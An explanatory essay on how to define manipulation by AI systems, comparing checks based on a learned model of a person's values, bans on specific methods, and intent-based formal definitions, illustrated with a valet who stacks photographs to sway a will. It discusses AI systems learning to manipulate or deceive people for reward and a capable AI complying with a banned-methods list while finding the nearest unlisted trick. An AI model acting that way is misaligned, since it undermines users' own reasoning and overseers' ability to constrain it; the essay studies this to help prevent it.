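# Defining manipulation by reference to a learned model of a person's values

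## What would it mean to judge influence by a model of a person's values?

Manipulation is influence on a person's beliefs, values or choices that is wrongful in a way that rational persuasion is not. Philosophers have long disputed what makes it wrongful. The dispute now matters in practice to people who build artificial intelligence, because a system that informs, advises or questions someone also changes what that person thinks and wants. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which lists influence and manipulation among the risks of malicious use. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) warns that a system may also learn to manipulate people when nobody intended it to, either by imitating manipulative passages in its training text or because manipulation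 gets it more human approval.

One proposed safeguard is to give the AI an approximate, learned model of what a particular person values and to forbid any influence that, according to the model, the person would not endorse. Endorsing an influence means approving of it, whether beforehand, afterwards or on idealised reflection.

### The valet and the photographs

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, illustrated the problem in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) with an ageing billionaire who is about to write his will and has to split his money among his grandnephews. He asks his valet for the family photo albums to look through while he decides, but he won't have time for all of them. The valet can change the will by putting a few warm or unpleasant pictures of one grandnephew on top of the pile. Every photograph is genuine, and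 the valet has not lied or made a threat.

Armstrong calls this clearly manipulative. He thinks it would be much better to bring a representative cross-section of the photographs, and better still to ask the billionaire which criteria he wants to use and then choose photographs that are representative and relevant to those. But these selections influence the will too, and so would refusing to fetch the albums. A rule against any influence would leave the valet with nothing he is allowed to do. The same rule would make some software useless. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a program that decides the order of a student's maths exercises. Its purpose is to change what the student believes.

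The rule has to distinguish between kinds of influence, and some of the categories are familiar. Rational persuasion offers reasons, and the recipient generally knows that someone is trying to change their mind. Deception is intentionally causing someone to believe what the deceiver thinks is false. Carroll and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation, since manipulation can also use true statements. For example, if I don't want you to board a plane, I can tell you about real recent crashes. Coercion leaves a person with only one acceptable option. Manipulation interferes with the person's reasoning, whereas coercion leaves it intact, since the victim gives in because that is the rational choice.

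Carroll and colleagues also offer a quick test. Someone who is aware of an influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't. Manipulation requires the person to be at least partly unaware. The test doesn't sort every case cleanly. The billionaire knows that his valet picked the photographs, but not how. Some influences also fit none of the categories comfortably. For example, viewers may learn nothing new from graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, yet the pictures don't clearly seem manipulative.

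### Learning what a person values

The model in the proposal comes from a line of research called value learning. Its premise is that human values are too complex to write into a program by hand, so the best hope may be to design a system that learns them, as Petersen argues in *Machines learning values* (2020). In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), Armstrong describes agents that learn values interactively from their programmers, other people or their environment. He warns that an agent with existing values has a motive to manipulate the process that will give it new ones.

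Daniel Dewey suggested an early version in 2011, which the LessWrong forum's reference page *Value Learning* summarises. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number according to how good it is. Dewey's agent does not receive one such function. It receives a pool of them, with a probability attached to each that depends on the history of its interactions so far. It then chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

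Σ P(U | h) · E[U | h, a],

where *h* is that history, P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function, and E[U | h, a] is how well the agent expects the action to turn out if U is right. A valet who thought it 70% likely that his employer cared only about kindness, and 30% likely that he also cared about flattery, would score each pile of photographs under both hypotheses and weight the scores 70 to 30.

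Ambitious value learning is the attempt to get the whole thing: an account of human values good enough to guide an AI in situations that nobody has met before. In an essay series that shares the title *Value Learning*, the aim is to give the AI the correct utility function and so avoid catastrophe. (Narrower kinds of value learning stop at someone's preferences for a single task.)

Armstrong has sketched how one might build such an account. As *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9* describes it, the procedure starts with "partial preferences", simple comparisons of the form "A is better than B", each tied to the picture of the world that the person had in mind when they expressed it. It sorts these comparisons by level. A wish not to be the sort of man who falls for flattery ranks above a preference for one nephew over another, because it is a preference about preferences.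 The procedure then combines the comparisons from the top level down, adjusting itself after each level, to produce a utility function over whole histories of the world. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Literature Review* summarises a related 2019 post by Armstrong in three steps: identify the preferences, synthesise a utility function from them, and check that the result is not terribly wrong. The review covers 22 researchers, whose theories of what human values are contradict one another, so an AI developer has no agreed target.

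From here on, "value model" means a learned, approximate representation of what one person values, which can be used to predict what that person would endorse.

### The proposal, and why it asks for less than everything

The proposal came out of an online exchange that began in January 2019. Armstrong had come to doubt that anyone could define manipulation without reference to human values, partly because an honest explainer chooses what to include and emphasise much as a manipulator does. One respondent agreed that the general problem looks unsolvable, and added that it is hard even to distinguish manipulation from asking people what they want. But the respondent thought something might work if the AI started with an imprecise model of what the person approves of, obtained through ambitious value learning, and used it to restrict its explanations, questions and attempts at influence. Armstrong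 agreed, saying that such notions are not entirely value-free but can be defined without the full set of human values.

The valet example shows why the mention of questions matters. Suppose the billionaire claims to care only whether his grandnephews were kind, but the valet knows that he also values flattery. With a little gentle coaxing, the valet could get him to admit it, and would then be free to choose photographs that bear on both. It is not obvious whether the valet would have discovered what his employer wants or steered him into wanting it. Armstrong also asks what follows if the admission would be true but only a thoroughly manipulative conversation would bring it out.

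Armstrong concedes that a partial account might be enough, but his 2018 essay leans the other way. The essay is about corrigibility, roughly the property of an AI that helps its user and keeps the user in control. An AI could learn from examples to avoid trickery, threats and slanted information, but Armstrong argues that this would be pointless if it could lead the person to the same outcome by gentler means. One then has to compare what the AI has led the person to do, believe or value with some idealised version of what that outcome should have been. But to know the ideal outcome, the AI must do nearly all the work of establishing human values, and once it has done that, it might as well maximise those values directly. On this view, corrigibility in its strong form is a subset of value learning and adds little to it.

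The essay allows for an AI that works out a range of acceptable outcomes and stays inside it, or one that knows the person ought to value "what's hidden in this safe" without knowing what the safe contains. Checking influence requires something closer to the acceptable range than to the ideal outcome, so an approximate model of the person's values may be enough. Armstrong also thought weaker forms of corrigibility were worth having in AI advisers that people use while they work on the larger problem (he called them "training wheels"). Paul Christiano, whose use of the concept the essay criticises, replied in the comments that one can judge an AI by what it is trying to achieve, or by how an idealised process of deliberation would judge its actions, without relying on long-term outcomes at all.

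### The check as a procedure

The 2019 exchange did not spell out an algorithm. Filled in, the check would go roughly like this:

1. The AI drafts a message. A question counts as a message, and so does a selection of photographs.
2. It predicts the effect on the person: what they will believe, want and choose after receiving it.
3. It runs the predicted influence through the value model, which estimates whether the person would endorse being influenced in that way.
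4. If the answer is yes, the AI sends the message. If the answer is no, it changes the draft and returns to step 2, or withholds the message.

A valet might draft a pile of photographs with several unflattering pictures of one nephew on top. He predicts that the order of the photographs will reduce the nephew's share. From his model of the billionaire, he judges that the old man would not want this to affect how he divides his money, so he reshuffles the pile to make it representative. He predicts that the billionaire will now recall each nephew about as fairly as the albums allow, so this version is acceptable. The valet only needs to recognise an influence that his employer would reject, and he can do this without knowing which division of the money would be best.

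The prediction in step 2 can be wrong even when the AI is scrupulously honest. A commenter on *The limits of corrigibility* imagined an AI that openly offers to lay out the best arguments for and against some moral view. It arranges them to be easy to follow, which also happens to make them very convincing. But the AI gives some kinds of moral argument slightly too much weight. The user can ask any number of questions, get truthful answers to all of them, and still end up convinced of something false. The AI would probably have predicted that the user would end up better informed, and a flawless value model would have rated that outcome as good.

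The value model can also fail if it is mistaken or if the person has no definite values for it to represent. In another of Armstrong's variations, the billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity but has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, so he asks the valet to educate him. The valet could push him towards effective altruism, get him to concentrate on administrative costs, or appeal to his emotions. All three approaches fit broadly within the billionaire's undeveloped values, but they would lead to different donations and change him in different ways. A test based on an accurate model of his present views might allow all of them. How accurate the model has to be is a separate problem, and greater accuracy would not help where the person's values are still undefined.

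The model's designers must also choose whose endorsement it should predict. Armstrong's billionaire may be going senile and want help deciding as he would have in his prime, while underestimating his decline and misremembering what he was like. The valet could defer to the man he is now, the man he was thirty years ago, or the younger man he mistakenly remembers being. Perfect models of all three might produce different verdicts on the same pile of photographs, and more data about the billionaire won't settle which verdict should count.

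A cruder version of the check asks people directly instead of using a model. Carroll and colleagues consider it for recommender systems, the programs that choose what a social media user sees next. A platform could ask its users how much time they would like to spend on it next month and take the answer into account, then ask them after a change whether they approve of it. This ties the idea of manipulation to something users have actually said. But it relies on companies whose interests conflict with some of the answers, and honouring some of the stated wishes might be unethical. An AI in constant conversation also can't stop to ask before every sentence, and asking is itself an influence. A model that predicts the answer is appealing because the AI wouldn't have to ask.

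### Four features in existing definitions

The check depends entirely on endorsement, whereas most existing definitions of manipulation rely on other features. Carroll and colleagues reviewed the earlier literature and found that definitions use various combinations of four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

An AI has an incentive to influence people if changing them raises the reward it receives in training. A recommender rewarded for engagement may earn more by nudging users into a long video series, because people who have already put hours into something are reluctant to stop. An incentive is not enough for manipulation, since the system may never learn to act on it. It isn't strictly necessary either, since a system with random settings could manipulate someone by chance, though this is very unlikely. Carroll and colleagues nevertheless expect training incentives to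 cause a significant share of the manipulation that AI systems learn in practice.

Intent is meant to separate a systematic pattern from an accident. Under their definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This implies nothing about consciousness or moral status. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent, but a definition that leaves it out will also cover a system that finds a harmful trick by chance while trying actions at random and never repeats it.

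Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. It matters because people can't consent to an influence they don't know about, or easily resist it. Covertness is hard to measure, because asking people whether they noticed the influence may prompt them to say yes, and even the designers of an opaque system may not know which strategies it uses.

Harm seems to be the most important feature, and it may be the hardest to define. Carroll and colleagues cite a counterfactual definition: an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. Some apparent manipulation seems to do good by that standard. When a country makes organ donation the default on its forms, registrations rise sharply, largely through inertia. Someone could reply that the default still bypasses people's deliberation, which is also a harm. Carroll and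 colleagues expect any line between harmful and beneficial shifts in belief and preference to be politically fraught in realistic settings.

A value model is most directly relevant to harm and covertness. It replaces a general judgment about which changes are bad with a prediction of what this person would say about this change, and it can reflect most people's objection to influence that works only while they don't notice it. The four-step check doesn't examine incentives or intent, which are facts about the influencer. A valet who stacks the pile out of spite and one who stacks it the same way out of carelessness would get the same verdict, unless the designers also let the value model judge the reason for the choice.

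## Can manipulation be recognised by its methods alone?

A value model takes a lot of work to build and can easily be wrong. A simpler alternative would be a rule that forbids the AI from lying, threatening people or flashing hidden messages at them, and allows any influence that avoids these methods. The same rule would apply to every user, so an auditor could check a transcript against it without knowing anything about the person involved.

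### Saying only true things

The shortest rule of this kind forbids false statements, but it misses several examples in Sunstein's *Manipulation*. A seller tells a naïve buyer that a house has needed no repairs for ten years, but doesn't mention the many repairs it will need in the next six months. An airline sells a ticket for "just $199", plus fees that bring the price to $299. Neither seller says anything false, but Sunstein counts both cases as deception because the seller intends the buyer to believe something untrue.

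The rule also forbids some falsehoods that people might welcome. A child who thinks the Earth is flat might be told that it is a perfect ball. This is untrue, because the Earth bulges at the equator, but it gives the child a much better idea of the Earth's shape. Sunstein recalls his mother telling his father that hospital tests had found nothing serious, when his father had a brain tumour and about a year to live. Sunstein says he doesn't know whether she was wrong to do so.

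Extending the rule from false statements to false impressions would cover the examples of the house and the ticket. Someone would then have to decide which false impressions matter, because every account of a complicated subject leaves some.

### Why explanation looks like manipulation

Armstrong's argument in the 2019 exchange is that no rule about methods can make this decision. He expects the temptation to manipulate to be present in almost any AI, including a friendly one. Either the AI needs people to do something for it, or its goals include their states of mind, since a friendly AI would at least want people to be happy. So it would be useful to forbid manipulation outright, and for that one has to distinguish it from explanation. The argument then runs as follows:

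1. Suppose an AI with entirely good motives wants to tell you something important, and that it is more intelligent than you are.
2. It can't pass on everything it knows. It simplifies, omits irrelevant details and some arguably relevant ones, emphasises whatever helps you to follow its position, and plays down whatever would only confuse you.
3. A smart manipulator does exactly the same things.
4. Truthfulness doesn't separate the two, because people can manipulate with nothing but the truth. Completeness doesn't either, because whoever tells the whole truth still chooses the order.
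5. The only remaining difference seems to be whether you end up with a better understanding of the situation.

Armstrong is uncomfortable with this conclusion. An AI rewarded for improving people's understanding is rewarded for producing particular mental states, whereas people usually object to a manipulator's means. One commenter replied that teachers also aim to produce a mental state in their students, and can measure understanding well enough. Armstrong answered that some religious groups regard secular education as indoctrination. Greater understanding tends to come with a more individualist outlook and less respect for traditional practices. He likes these changes but accepts that they are changes in values and that people with different values could object to them.

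Teachers try to change what their students understand, so aiming at someone's state of mind can't itself be the forbidden method. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a later essay on the same difficulty, argues that an advanced AI could not successfully explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener ends up understanding it. It adds that beliefs and desires are entangled, so even plain facts can change what a person wants.

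Step 5 needs a little more argument. Two people who behave identically could still have different aims, and Armstrong doesn't rule out that the aim determines whether the behaviour is manipulative. But steps 2 to 4 already raise a problem for a rule based on observable methods, which would have to specify how much omission is too much, or which details an honest explainer may drop.

### True data, worse choices

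Better understanding isn't a sufficient test either, as one respondent showed with a small example. A person must choose between two options without knowing their average returns. They expect 1 from the first and 2 from the second, and their uncertainty about each follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The true average returns are 1/2 and 2/3, so the person overestimates both options but ranks them correctly. They choose the second and earn an average of 2/3 each time, the best they can do.

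Now an adviser shows them a large number of real results from the second option and none from the first. Their estimate for the second falls from 2 to about 2/3. Their estimate for the first is still 1, so they switch to it, and earn 1/2. They lose

2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6

on every choice.

It doesn't take much data to do this. If single results also vary around their average with a variance of 1, the person's estimate after *n* results averaging 2/3 is

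(2 + 2n/3) / (n + 1).

This equals 1 when *n* is 3, so four typical results are enough to make them switch. Every result was genuine, and the total error in their two estimates falls from 11/6 at the start to 1/2 with plenty of data. The respondent argued that if the adviser did this intentionally, it should count as a form of manipulation.

A person who keeps choosing, and learns from the results, will recover. After about three disappointing returns from the first option, their estimate for it will drop below 2/3 and they'll switch back. The ageing billionaire can't recover this way because he writes his will only once.

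One might object that the person's understanding didn't really improve, because they used to know which option was better and now they don't. That's true, and one could fix the measure of understanding by giving more weight to beliefs that bear on the choice. But the measure would then depend on what the person is choosing between and what they want from the choice. The example stipulates that they want higher returns, whereas an AI dealing with a real person would have to find out what they want.

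A stricter rule about methods would also fix the example. If the adviser had to provide equally good data on every option, the person would learn both returns and stay with the second. The difficulty comes back when options have more than one feature. Sunstein describes a property company that gets prospective tenants to focus on the monthly price rather than the very high costs of electricity, water, repairs and upkeep. A rule could require the company to mention all costs, but it couldn't require a description of everything about the flat. Whether the company should mention street noise depends on how much the tenant minds noise.

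Banning all selective disclosure would also catch practices that few people would call manipulation. *How to incentivize self-interested agents to explore when they prefer to exploit* (2024) considers a principal, such as a recommendation platform, that wants people to try options they would otherwise pass over. Trying them produces information about which options are good. The scheme only works if the principal withholds some of what it knows. Each interaction is a case of Bayesian persuasion, in which someone uses an information advantage to convince another person to take a particular action.

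### Covertness, bypassed reason, trickery and pressure

Philosophers have proposed better rules than "don't lie" and "don't omit". Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, whose definition Carroll and colleagues quote, define manipulation as intentional and covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. This accounts well for the valet, and nobody has to decide how much Henry deserves to apply it. The billionaire doesn't know that the order of the photographs is affecting him, and the order works because a few vivid pictures count for more than they should. The definition also explains why being open about an influence often defuses it. If the valet said, "I put these on top so that you'd leave Henry less", the billionaire could discount the photographs.

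Covertness is the part of this definition that depends least on anyone's values. Whether a person knows how a system is trying to change them is a question of fact, though a hard one. But a test based on covertness would count too many things as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues note that many AI systems may already count as covert because people don't understand how they work. Anyone who explains something is also covert to some extent, since nobody announces every detail they have chosen to leave out. An explainer who wanted to disclose the important omissions would have to know which ones would matter to the listener.

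Whether an appeal exploits a weakness depends more directly on the person's values. Sunstein retells a scene from the television series *Mad Men*, in which the advertising man Don Draper pitches a campaign for Kodak's new slide projector. He shows pictures of his own once-happy family, now broken, talks about nostalgia, and wins the clients over. For Kodak's executives, being moved was decent evidence that customers would be moved too, so their feelings were relevant to the decision. For a customer who sees the advertisement, nostalgia might be an excellent reason to buy a projector or a very poor one, depending on how much they care about looking at old family pictures.

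Carroll and colleagues draw on Noggle's survey of the philosophical literature, which describes three common accounts of manipulation: as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure. These accounts depend on values to different degrees.

Some ways of bypassing reason are easy to identify without a value model. A subliminal message gives the recipient nothing to reason about, whatever they value. Emotional appeals are harder to classify. Kenton and colleagues proposed a definition for AI systems that includes bypassed deliberation, and acknowledged that it was broad. Carroll and colleagues note that this definition might incorrectly label a story that plays on emotions as harmful. Separating such a story from an illegitimate appeal requires saying when an emotion distracts the person and when it responds to something that matters to them.

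Trickery puts people in what Noggle calls a faulty mental state. We can tell whether a belief is faulty by checking it against the facts, but that isn't enough for fear, affection and attention, which tricksters also influence. The billionaire may believe nothing false about Henry after looking through the stacked pile. But he has been thinking about the wrong things, where "wrong" means something like "not what he would want to base his will on".

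Pressure needn't be covert. In another of Sunstein's cases, a father tries to get his adult child to visit him in a remote part of California. He says that he raised the child for all those years, that it wasn't always fun, and that he may not live much longer. All of this might be true, and none of it is hidden. With the same words, the father is giving a reason if the child believes that children owe their parents visits, but pressing on guilt if the child has thought about that idea and rejected it.

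Google DeepMind has tried to make a process-based account measurable. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define manipulation as deliberately circumventing or degrading someone's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They consider this process always harmful, and distinguish that harm from harmful outcomes, which occur only if the attempt changes the person's beliefs or behaviour to their detriment. The distinction is useful because developers can observe a model's behaviour before they release it, but often can't observe its eventual effects on people. The researchers therefore count how often a model uses manipulative cues.

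The account still needs a notion of relevance. Akbulut and colleagues say that rational persuasion works by giving people "relevant facts, sound reasons, and trustworthy evidence". Soundness and trustworthiness could be judged without knowing much about the recipient, but relevance generally can't. The design of their experiments shows how easily a process-based measure can miss the selective use of facts. People in the control group read information cards instead of talking to an AI, and the researchers had chosen the cards to favour one option. This is a sensible baseline for measuring what conversation adds, but it means that a one-sided selection of facts, which is the valet's whole technique, is present in both groups.

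Someone who defines manipulation by its methods could accept that it isn't always wrong, as Sunstein does. He wants to define manipulation first and judge it afterwards, and thinks that a doctor who manipulates a patient to reduce a serious health risk may be doing the right thing. On that view, a definition by method doesn't have to agree with anyone's values. But an AI deciding whether to send a message needs to judge both whether the message is manipulative and whether sending it would be wrong. People may also not separate these two judgments in practice. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* suggests that they tend to call an interaction "counsel" when it seems good and "manipulation" when it seems bad.

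### Three replies to Armstrong

The respondent who gave the two-option example didn't accept that manipulation is indefinable. In the respondent's view, Armstrong had shown only that naive attempts to specify it fail, and it would be quite difficult to argue compellingly that no specification exists. Manipulation might have a specification people can understand, or one too complex for them to grasp, or the word might cover several conflicting ideas. *Conceptual Analysis for AI Alignment* sets out what to do in each case. If careful analysis finds a simple core to a concept, researchers can try to build algorithms around it. Analysis might instead find several cores, as with "number", which covers both counting and ordering. If there is no simple core, developers will probably have to use machine learning to get the concept into an AI.

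The reply is logically correct, but it gives developers nothing to use yet, and the record of conceptual analysis isn't encouraging. A commenter on the essay linked to an argument that the method has been a complete failure, and Sunstein doubts that any single definition of manipulation will cover all the cases. If developers fall back on machine learning, they will presumably train the system on people's judgments about which influences are acceptable. A system trained that way is already much closer to a value model than to a list of methods.

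Another commenter suggested defining good explanation instead of bad influence. This would work like a whitelist in computer security, which rejects everything not on it and is typically more secure than a blacklist, which accepts everything not on it. That is an advantage when the AI may invent tricks nobody has thought of. Armstrong replied that explanation can probably be defined, but that he wasn't confident about "explanation with no manipulation". The two-option example supports him, because a set of accurate results from the second option would look like a good explanation of that option. To exclude it, a whitelist would have to cover what the recipient will do with the information. It would also have to allow encouragement, jokes and questions, or it would reject a lot of harmless conversation.

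The same commenter made a more precise proposal that the AI choose information by its value to the recipient. In decision theory, the value of information is how much a person expects their decision to improve if they learn something before making it. The AI would estimate this value from a rough model of the user's current beliefs and preferences, and would no longer need to aim for a particular set of mental states.

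The respondent raised several problems. Telling someone a truth that only makes them sadder has no value to them by this measure, but it doesn't seem to be manipulation. Manipulation also seems to differ in kind from unhelpful information, whereas value of information is a matter of degree. The most serious problem is that the calculation assumes the recipient's beliefs are correct. On those beliefs, information can never have negative value, because the person expects to be able to ignore it if it doesn't help.

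The two-option example shows how much this matters. Let R₂ be the second option's average return, which the person thinks is probably around 2. To them, learning it exactly is worth

E[max(1, R₂)] − 2 ≈ 0.083

per choice, because they see a 16% chance that it will turn out to be below 1, in which case they would switch. In fact it costs them 1/6, or about 0.167. Learning the first option's return is also worth about 0.083 to them by the same calculation, and that information would do them no harm, since they would stay with the second option. An AI that ranked messages by this number would have no reason to prefer the harmless one.

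The natural correction is to have the AI use its own knowledge to score each message by how much better off the recipient will actually be. With the true returns, data about the second option alone scores −1/6, while complete data and saying nothing both score zero. The AI would therefore avoid the harmful message, but it would be indifferent between informing the person fully and leaving them with two badly inflated estimates. To calculate any of these scores, it must also know what the recipient counts as being better off. The criterion was meant to avoid judging mental states, but it therefore needs a model of the person's preferences.

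### What a list of banned methods can do

Armstrong thinks there is no boundary between manipulation and explanation, but accepts that extreme manipulation differs from explanation. He suggests banning certain practices, especially while an AI's abilities are limited, to push it towards behaviour that is less likely to be manipulative, though he isn't sure this would help.

A ban seems defensible for a short list of methods that hardly anyone would endorse in ordinary conversation, such as threats, fabricated evidence and subliminal messages. The AI can check a draft against the list before it consults the value model, so a mistake in the model can't lead it to allow a threat. The ban also protects people the AI knows very little about, because applying it doesn't require learning anything about a particular user. Choosing the list still involves a value judgement, based on what people in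 general object to.

A list of banned methods gets worse as it gets longer, because a ban on emotional appeals or on exploiting biases, for example, will also prohibit some harmless messages. Legislators have dealt with this by adding a condition about results. Akbulut and colleagues describe Article 5 of the EU's AI Act as prohibiting subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

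A capable AI can also comply with every item on the list and look for the nearest method that isn't on it. The valet could easily find one. He doesn't need threats or forged photographs, and if a rule stopped him from putting unflattering pictures on top, he could still put them second.

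## Does manipulation depend on what the influencer is trying to do?

When the valet moves the unflattering pictures from first place to second, he changes his method, but he is still trying to get Henry a smaller share of the money. Under an intent-based definition, influence is manipulative because of what the influencer is trying to bring about, so the definition also covers tricks that nobody has thought of yet. To apply it to an AI, we need an account of "trying" that doesn't assume the AI has feelings or a conscience.

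### What it takes to intend an outcome

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome.

- An agent intends an *action* if it performs the action, could have done something else, and expects no alternative to turn out better, given its own beliefs and preferences.
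- It intends to *affect* something, such as Henry's share, if fixing that thing in advance would remove its reason for the action.
- It intends to *bring about* a particular result, such as a smaller share for Henry, if it intends to affect the share, thinks this result possible, and expects no other possible result to be better.

The condition for intending to affect an outcome O by an action *a* is

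EU(*a*) ≤ max EU(*a′*, with O′ fixed at the value *a* would give it).

Here EU is expected utility, the maximum is taken over a chosen "reference set" of alternatives *a′*, and O′ is a set of outcomes that includes O. O′ can include other outcomes because agents often act for several reasons at once. It must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would satisfy the inequality, which excludes side effects.

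Suppose the valet gains 10 if Henry's share falls, and the extra effort of picking out the unflattering photographs lowers his payoff by 1. The stacked pile is then worth 9 to him and a representative pile is worth 0. If Henry's share were certain to fall anyway, the representative pile would be worth 10 and the stacked pile would still be worth 9, so he wouldn't stack it. The valet therefore intends to affect Henry's share.

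A hurried valet might bring the nearest album, which happens to show Henry at his worst. He doesn't care about the will, but saving time is worth 1 to him. If Henry's share were held fixed, the representative pile would still be worth 0 to the valet. He therefore doesn't intend to reduce the share, even if he can see that the album will reduce it.

Whether the valet intends to affect Henry's share can depend on the reference set, meaning the alternatives his choice is compared with. Suppose he gets 5 from pleasing his employer and only 1 from a cut in Henry's share, and loses 1 to the trouble of fetching any albums at all. The stacked pile is then worth 5 + 1 − 1 = 5 to him. If the alternative is fetching nothing, pleasing his employer is reason enough to fetch the stacked pile, because fetching nothing would also be worth 5 if the old man were going to be pleased anyway. The valet therefore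 doesn't intend to affect Henry's share. If the alternative is a representative pile, which is worth 4, he does intend to affect it, because the cut in Henry's share is his whole reason for stacking the pile.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the reference set may need to include what society regards as the moral choice. The definition would then cover this valet. But someone would have to decide which selection of photographs is the moral one, so the definition of intent would already depend on a judgement about acceptable influence.

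### Repairs to the definition, and a version from criminal law

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found two faults in an older definition of intending to bring about a result. It can count an agent as intending something it has no power over, and it can leave out the result that was actually the agent's reason for acting. They illustrate both with a recommender that scores a point whenever a user watches. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which guarantees the point. Because this is the best case for the recommender, the older definition implies that it intends the user to "watch" only when the user is asleep.

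Their own definition of intention is based on which results, in which circumstances, gave the agent its reason to act. An agent intends a result if guaranteeing the same result under some other course of action would make that course just as good. The agent must also believe that it can influence the result. They prove that an intended result must lie on a causal path from the agent's decision to something it values. For the valet, the path runs from the photographs to the billionaire's recollections, to the will, and then to the valet's satisfaction. He therefore intends to distort the recollections as well as to change the will.

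Criminal law similarly treats the means a person chooses as intended. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) cites an English case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official, because the bribe was his means of exposing the mayor. By the same reasoning, a valet who stacks the pile to help a deserving nephew still intends the distortion.

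Ashton's most basic definition, as Carroll and colleagues summarise it, has four conditions: the system has alternatives, it can observe whether the result occurs, it foresees that its action will cause the result, and the result benefits it. The spiteful valet meets all four if he can find out what is in the will. The observation condition is awkward for a chatbot, because the conversation may end before the user decides anything.

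Foresight is also difficult to establish. An algorithm's predictions might be easier to inspect than a defendant's mind, but Ashton points out that some reinforcement learning systems never explicitly predict the results of their actions. They learn by trial and error which actions are rewarded. Such a system could become very good at steering people without meeting a condition that requires foresight.

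### Deception as an intended effect of a false belief

Ward and other co-authors built a definition of deception on the same foundations in 2023. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it. An agent S deceives an agent T about a statement φ if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

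Belief is defined here by behaviour, so T believes φ if T acts as though it had observed that φ was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ was false.

The paper's example is a war game. A defender is strong nine times out of ten, and an attacker can see whether it defends or retreats but not whether it is strong. The defender gets 2 if no attack comes, plus 1 for doing what suits its strength (defending if strong, retreating if weak). A weak defender does best to defend and earn 2, since retreating would provoke an attack and leave it with 1. The attacker then holds back, as it would if it had seen that the defender was strong, so it has a false belief. If the attacker were certain to hold back anyway, the weak defender would retreat and earn 3. It therefore defends in order to prevent the attack, and the game meets the definition of deception even though the defender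 makes no statement.

This definition can also cover the valet. The billionaire may believe nothing false about Henry, but he acts as though the pile were a fair sample of the albums, and he would have discounted the pictures on top if he had known it wasn't. The valet knows it isn't and intends the change in the will. The definition doesn't cover the Californian father who plays on his child's guilt, since everything the child believes may be true. It would need another condition to cover manipulation that involves no false belief.

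### Side effects, recklessness and no intent at all

None of these definitions covers the hurried valet, because Henry's loss is only a side effect of saving time. Criminal law is often stricter. Ashton describes the category of oblique intent, which covers side effects that a person knows to be virtually certain. The standard example is someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it. The passengers' deaths aren't part of the plan, but in England, knowing that they are virtually certain can be enough for murder. A companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021), uses the example to extend Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach to cover foreseen side effects.

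Ashton expects algorithms to cause more harm as a side effect than on purpose, and the same seems plausible for manipulation. A recommender that optimizes for viewing time does not aim to make users lose sleep or change their opinions for its own sake. But whether an influencer foresees an effect is a poor test of manipulation on its own. A doctor who reports a bad test result is virtually certain that it will change what the patient wants to do next, but reporting it is not manipulation. Anyone who gives relevant news to someone making a decision has similar foresight.

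The philosopher Marcia Baron has a less demanding account of manipulation. As Carroll and colleagues report it, a manipulator needn't be aware of any intent to manipulate. It is enough to intend some aim and be reckless about how one achieves it. In law, recklessness is roughly consciously taking an unreasonable risk, whereas a negligent person may not notice the risk but should have. The hurried valet is reckless if he suspects that the album is one-sided and brings it anyway, but at most negligent if the thought never occurs to him.

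The concept of recklessness fits a persuasive AI quite well. A system set to sell subscriptions may have no plan to mislead anyone and still choose its arguments without regard to whether they mislead. Ashton thinks preventing recklessness is in many ways harder for a programmer than preventing intended harm, because it requires an outside standard of acceptable risk and a ranking of bad outcomes by severity. A value model could help with the ranking, since it estimates how much a particular person would mind being influenced in a particular way. Small risks also add up over many interactions. If each conversation has a 0.1% chance of misleading someone badly, the chance of this happening at least once in 1,000 independent conversations is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

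Kenton and colleagues (2021), who wrote about language agents, left intent out of their definition altogether. According to Carroll and colleagues, they look instead for harms such as bypassed deliberation and faulty mental states, and ask whether the person's response benefits the system, judging by the system's objective function. This avoids having to establish what a neural network foresees or plans. It also covers a system that stumbles on a manipulative habit and keeps it because the habit pays. (Training can reward influence in this way whether or not the system intends anything.)

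I would not want to rely on proof of intent to protect users, and a regulator probably shouldn't either, because the billionaire's will is the same whether the valet was spiteful or in a hurry. Intent is more useful for predicting what the valet will do next. If someone hides the albums, a hurried valet will bring whatever is nearest, while a spiteful one will look for another way to hurt Henry.

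### Why the definition still needs a value model

A teacher can meet the formal conditions as easily as the valet can. Suppose she gains 10 if her pupil understands fractions and loses 1 by giving the lesson. She would skip the lesson if the pupil were going to understand fractions anyway, so she intends to change what the pupil believes, in the same sense that the valet intends to change the will.

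The recommender example gives the same result. In Ward and colleagues' example, half the users like comedy, half like drama, and all of them will also watch addictive material. The program can earn a perfect score either by matching each user's taste or by showing everyone the addictive material. If the baseline is a program that shows only comedies, both policies count as intentionally getting drama lovers to watch. The intent to get people to watch therefore doesn't distinguish the manipulative policy from the other one.

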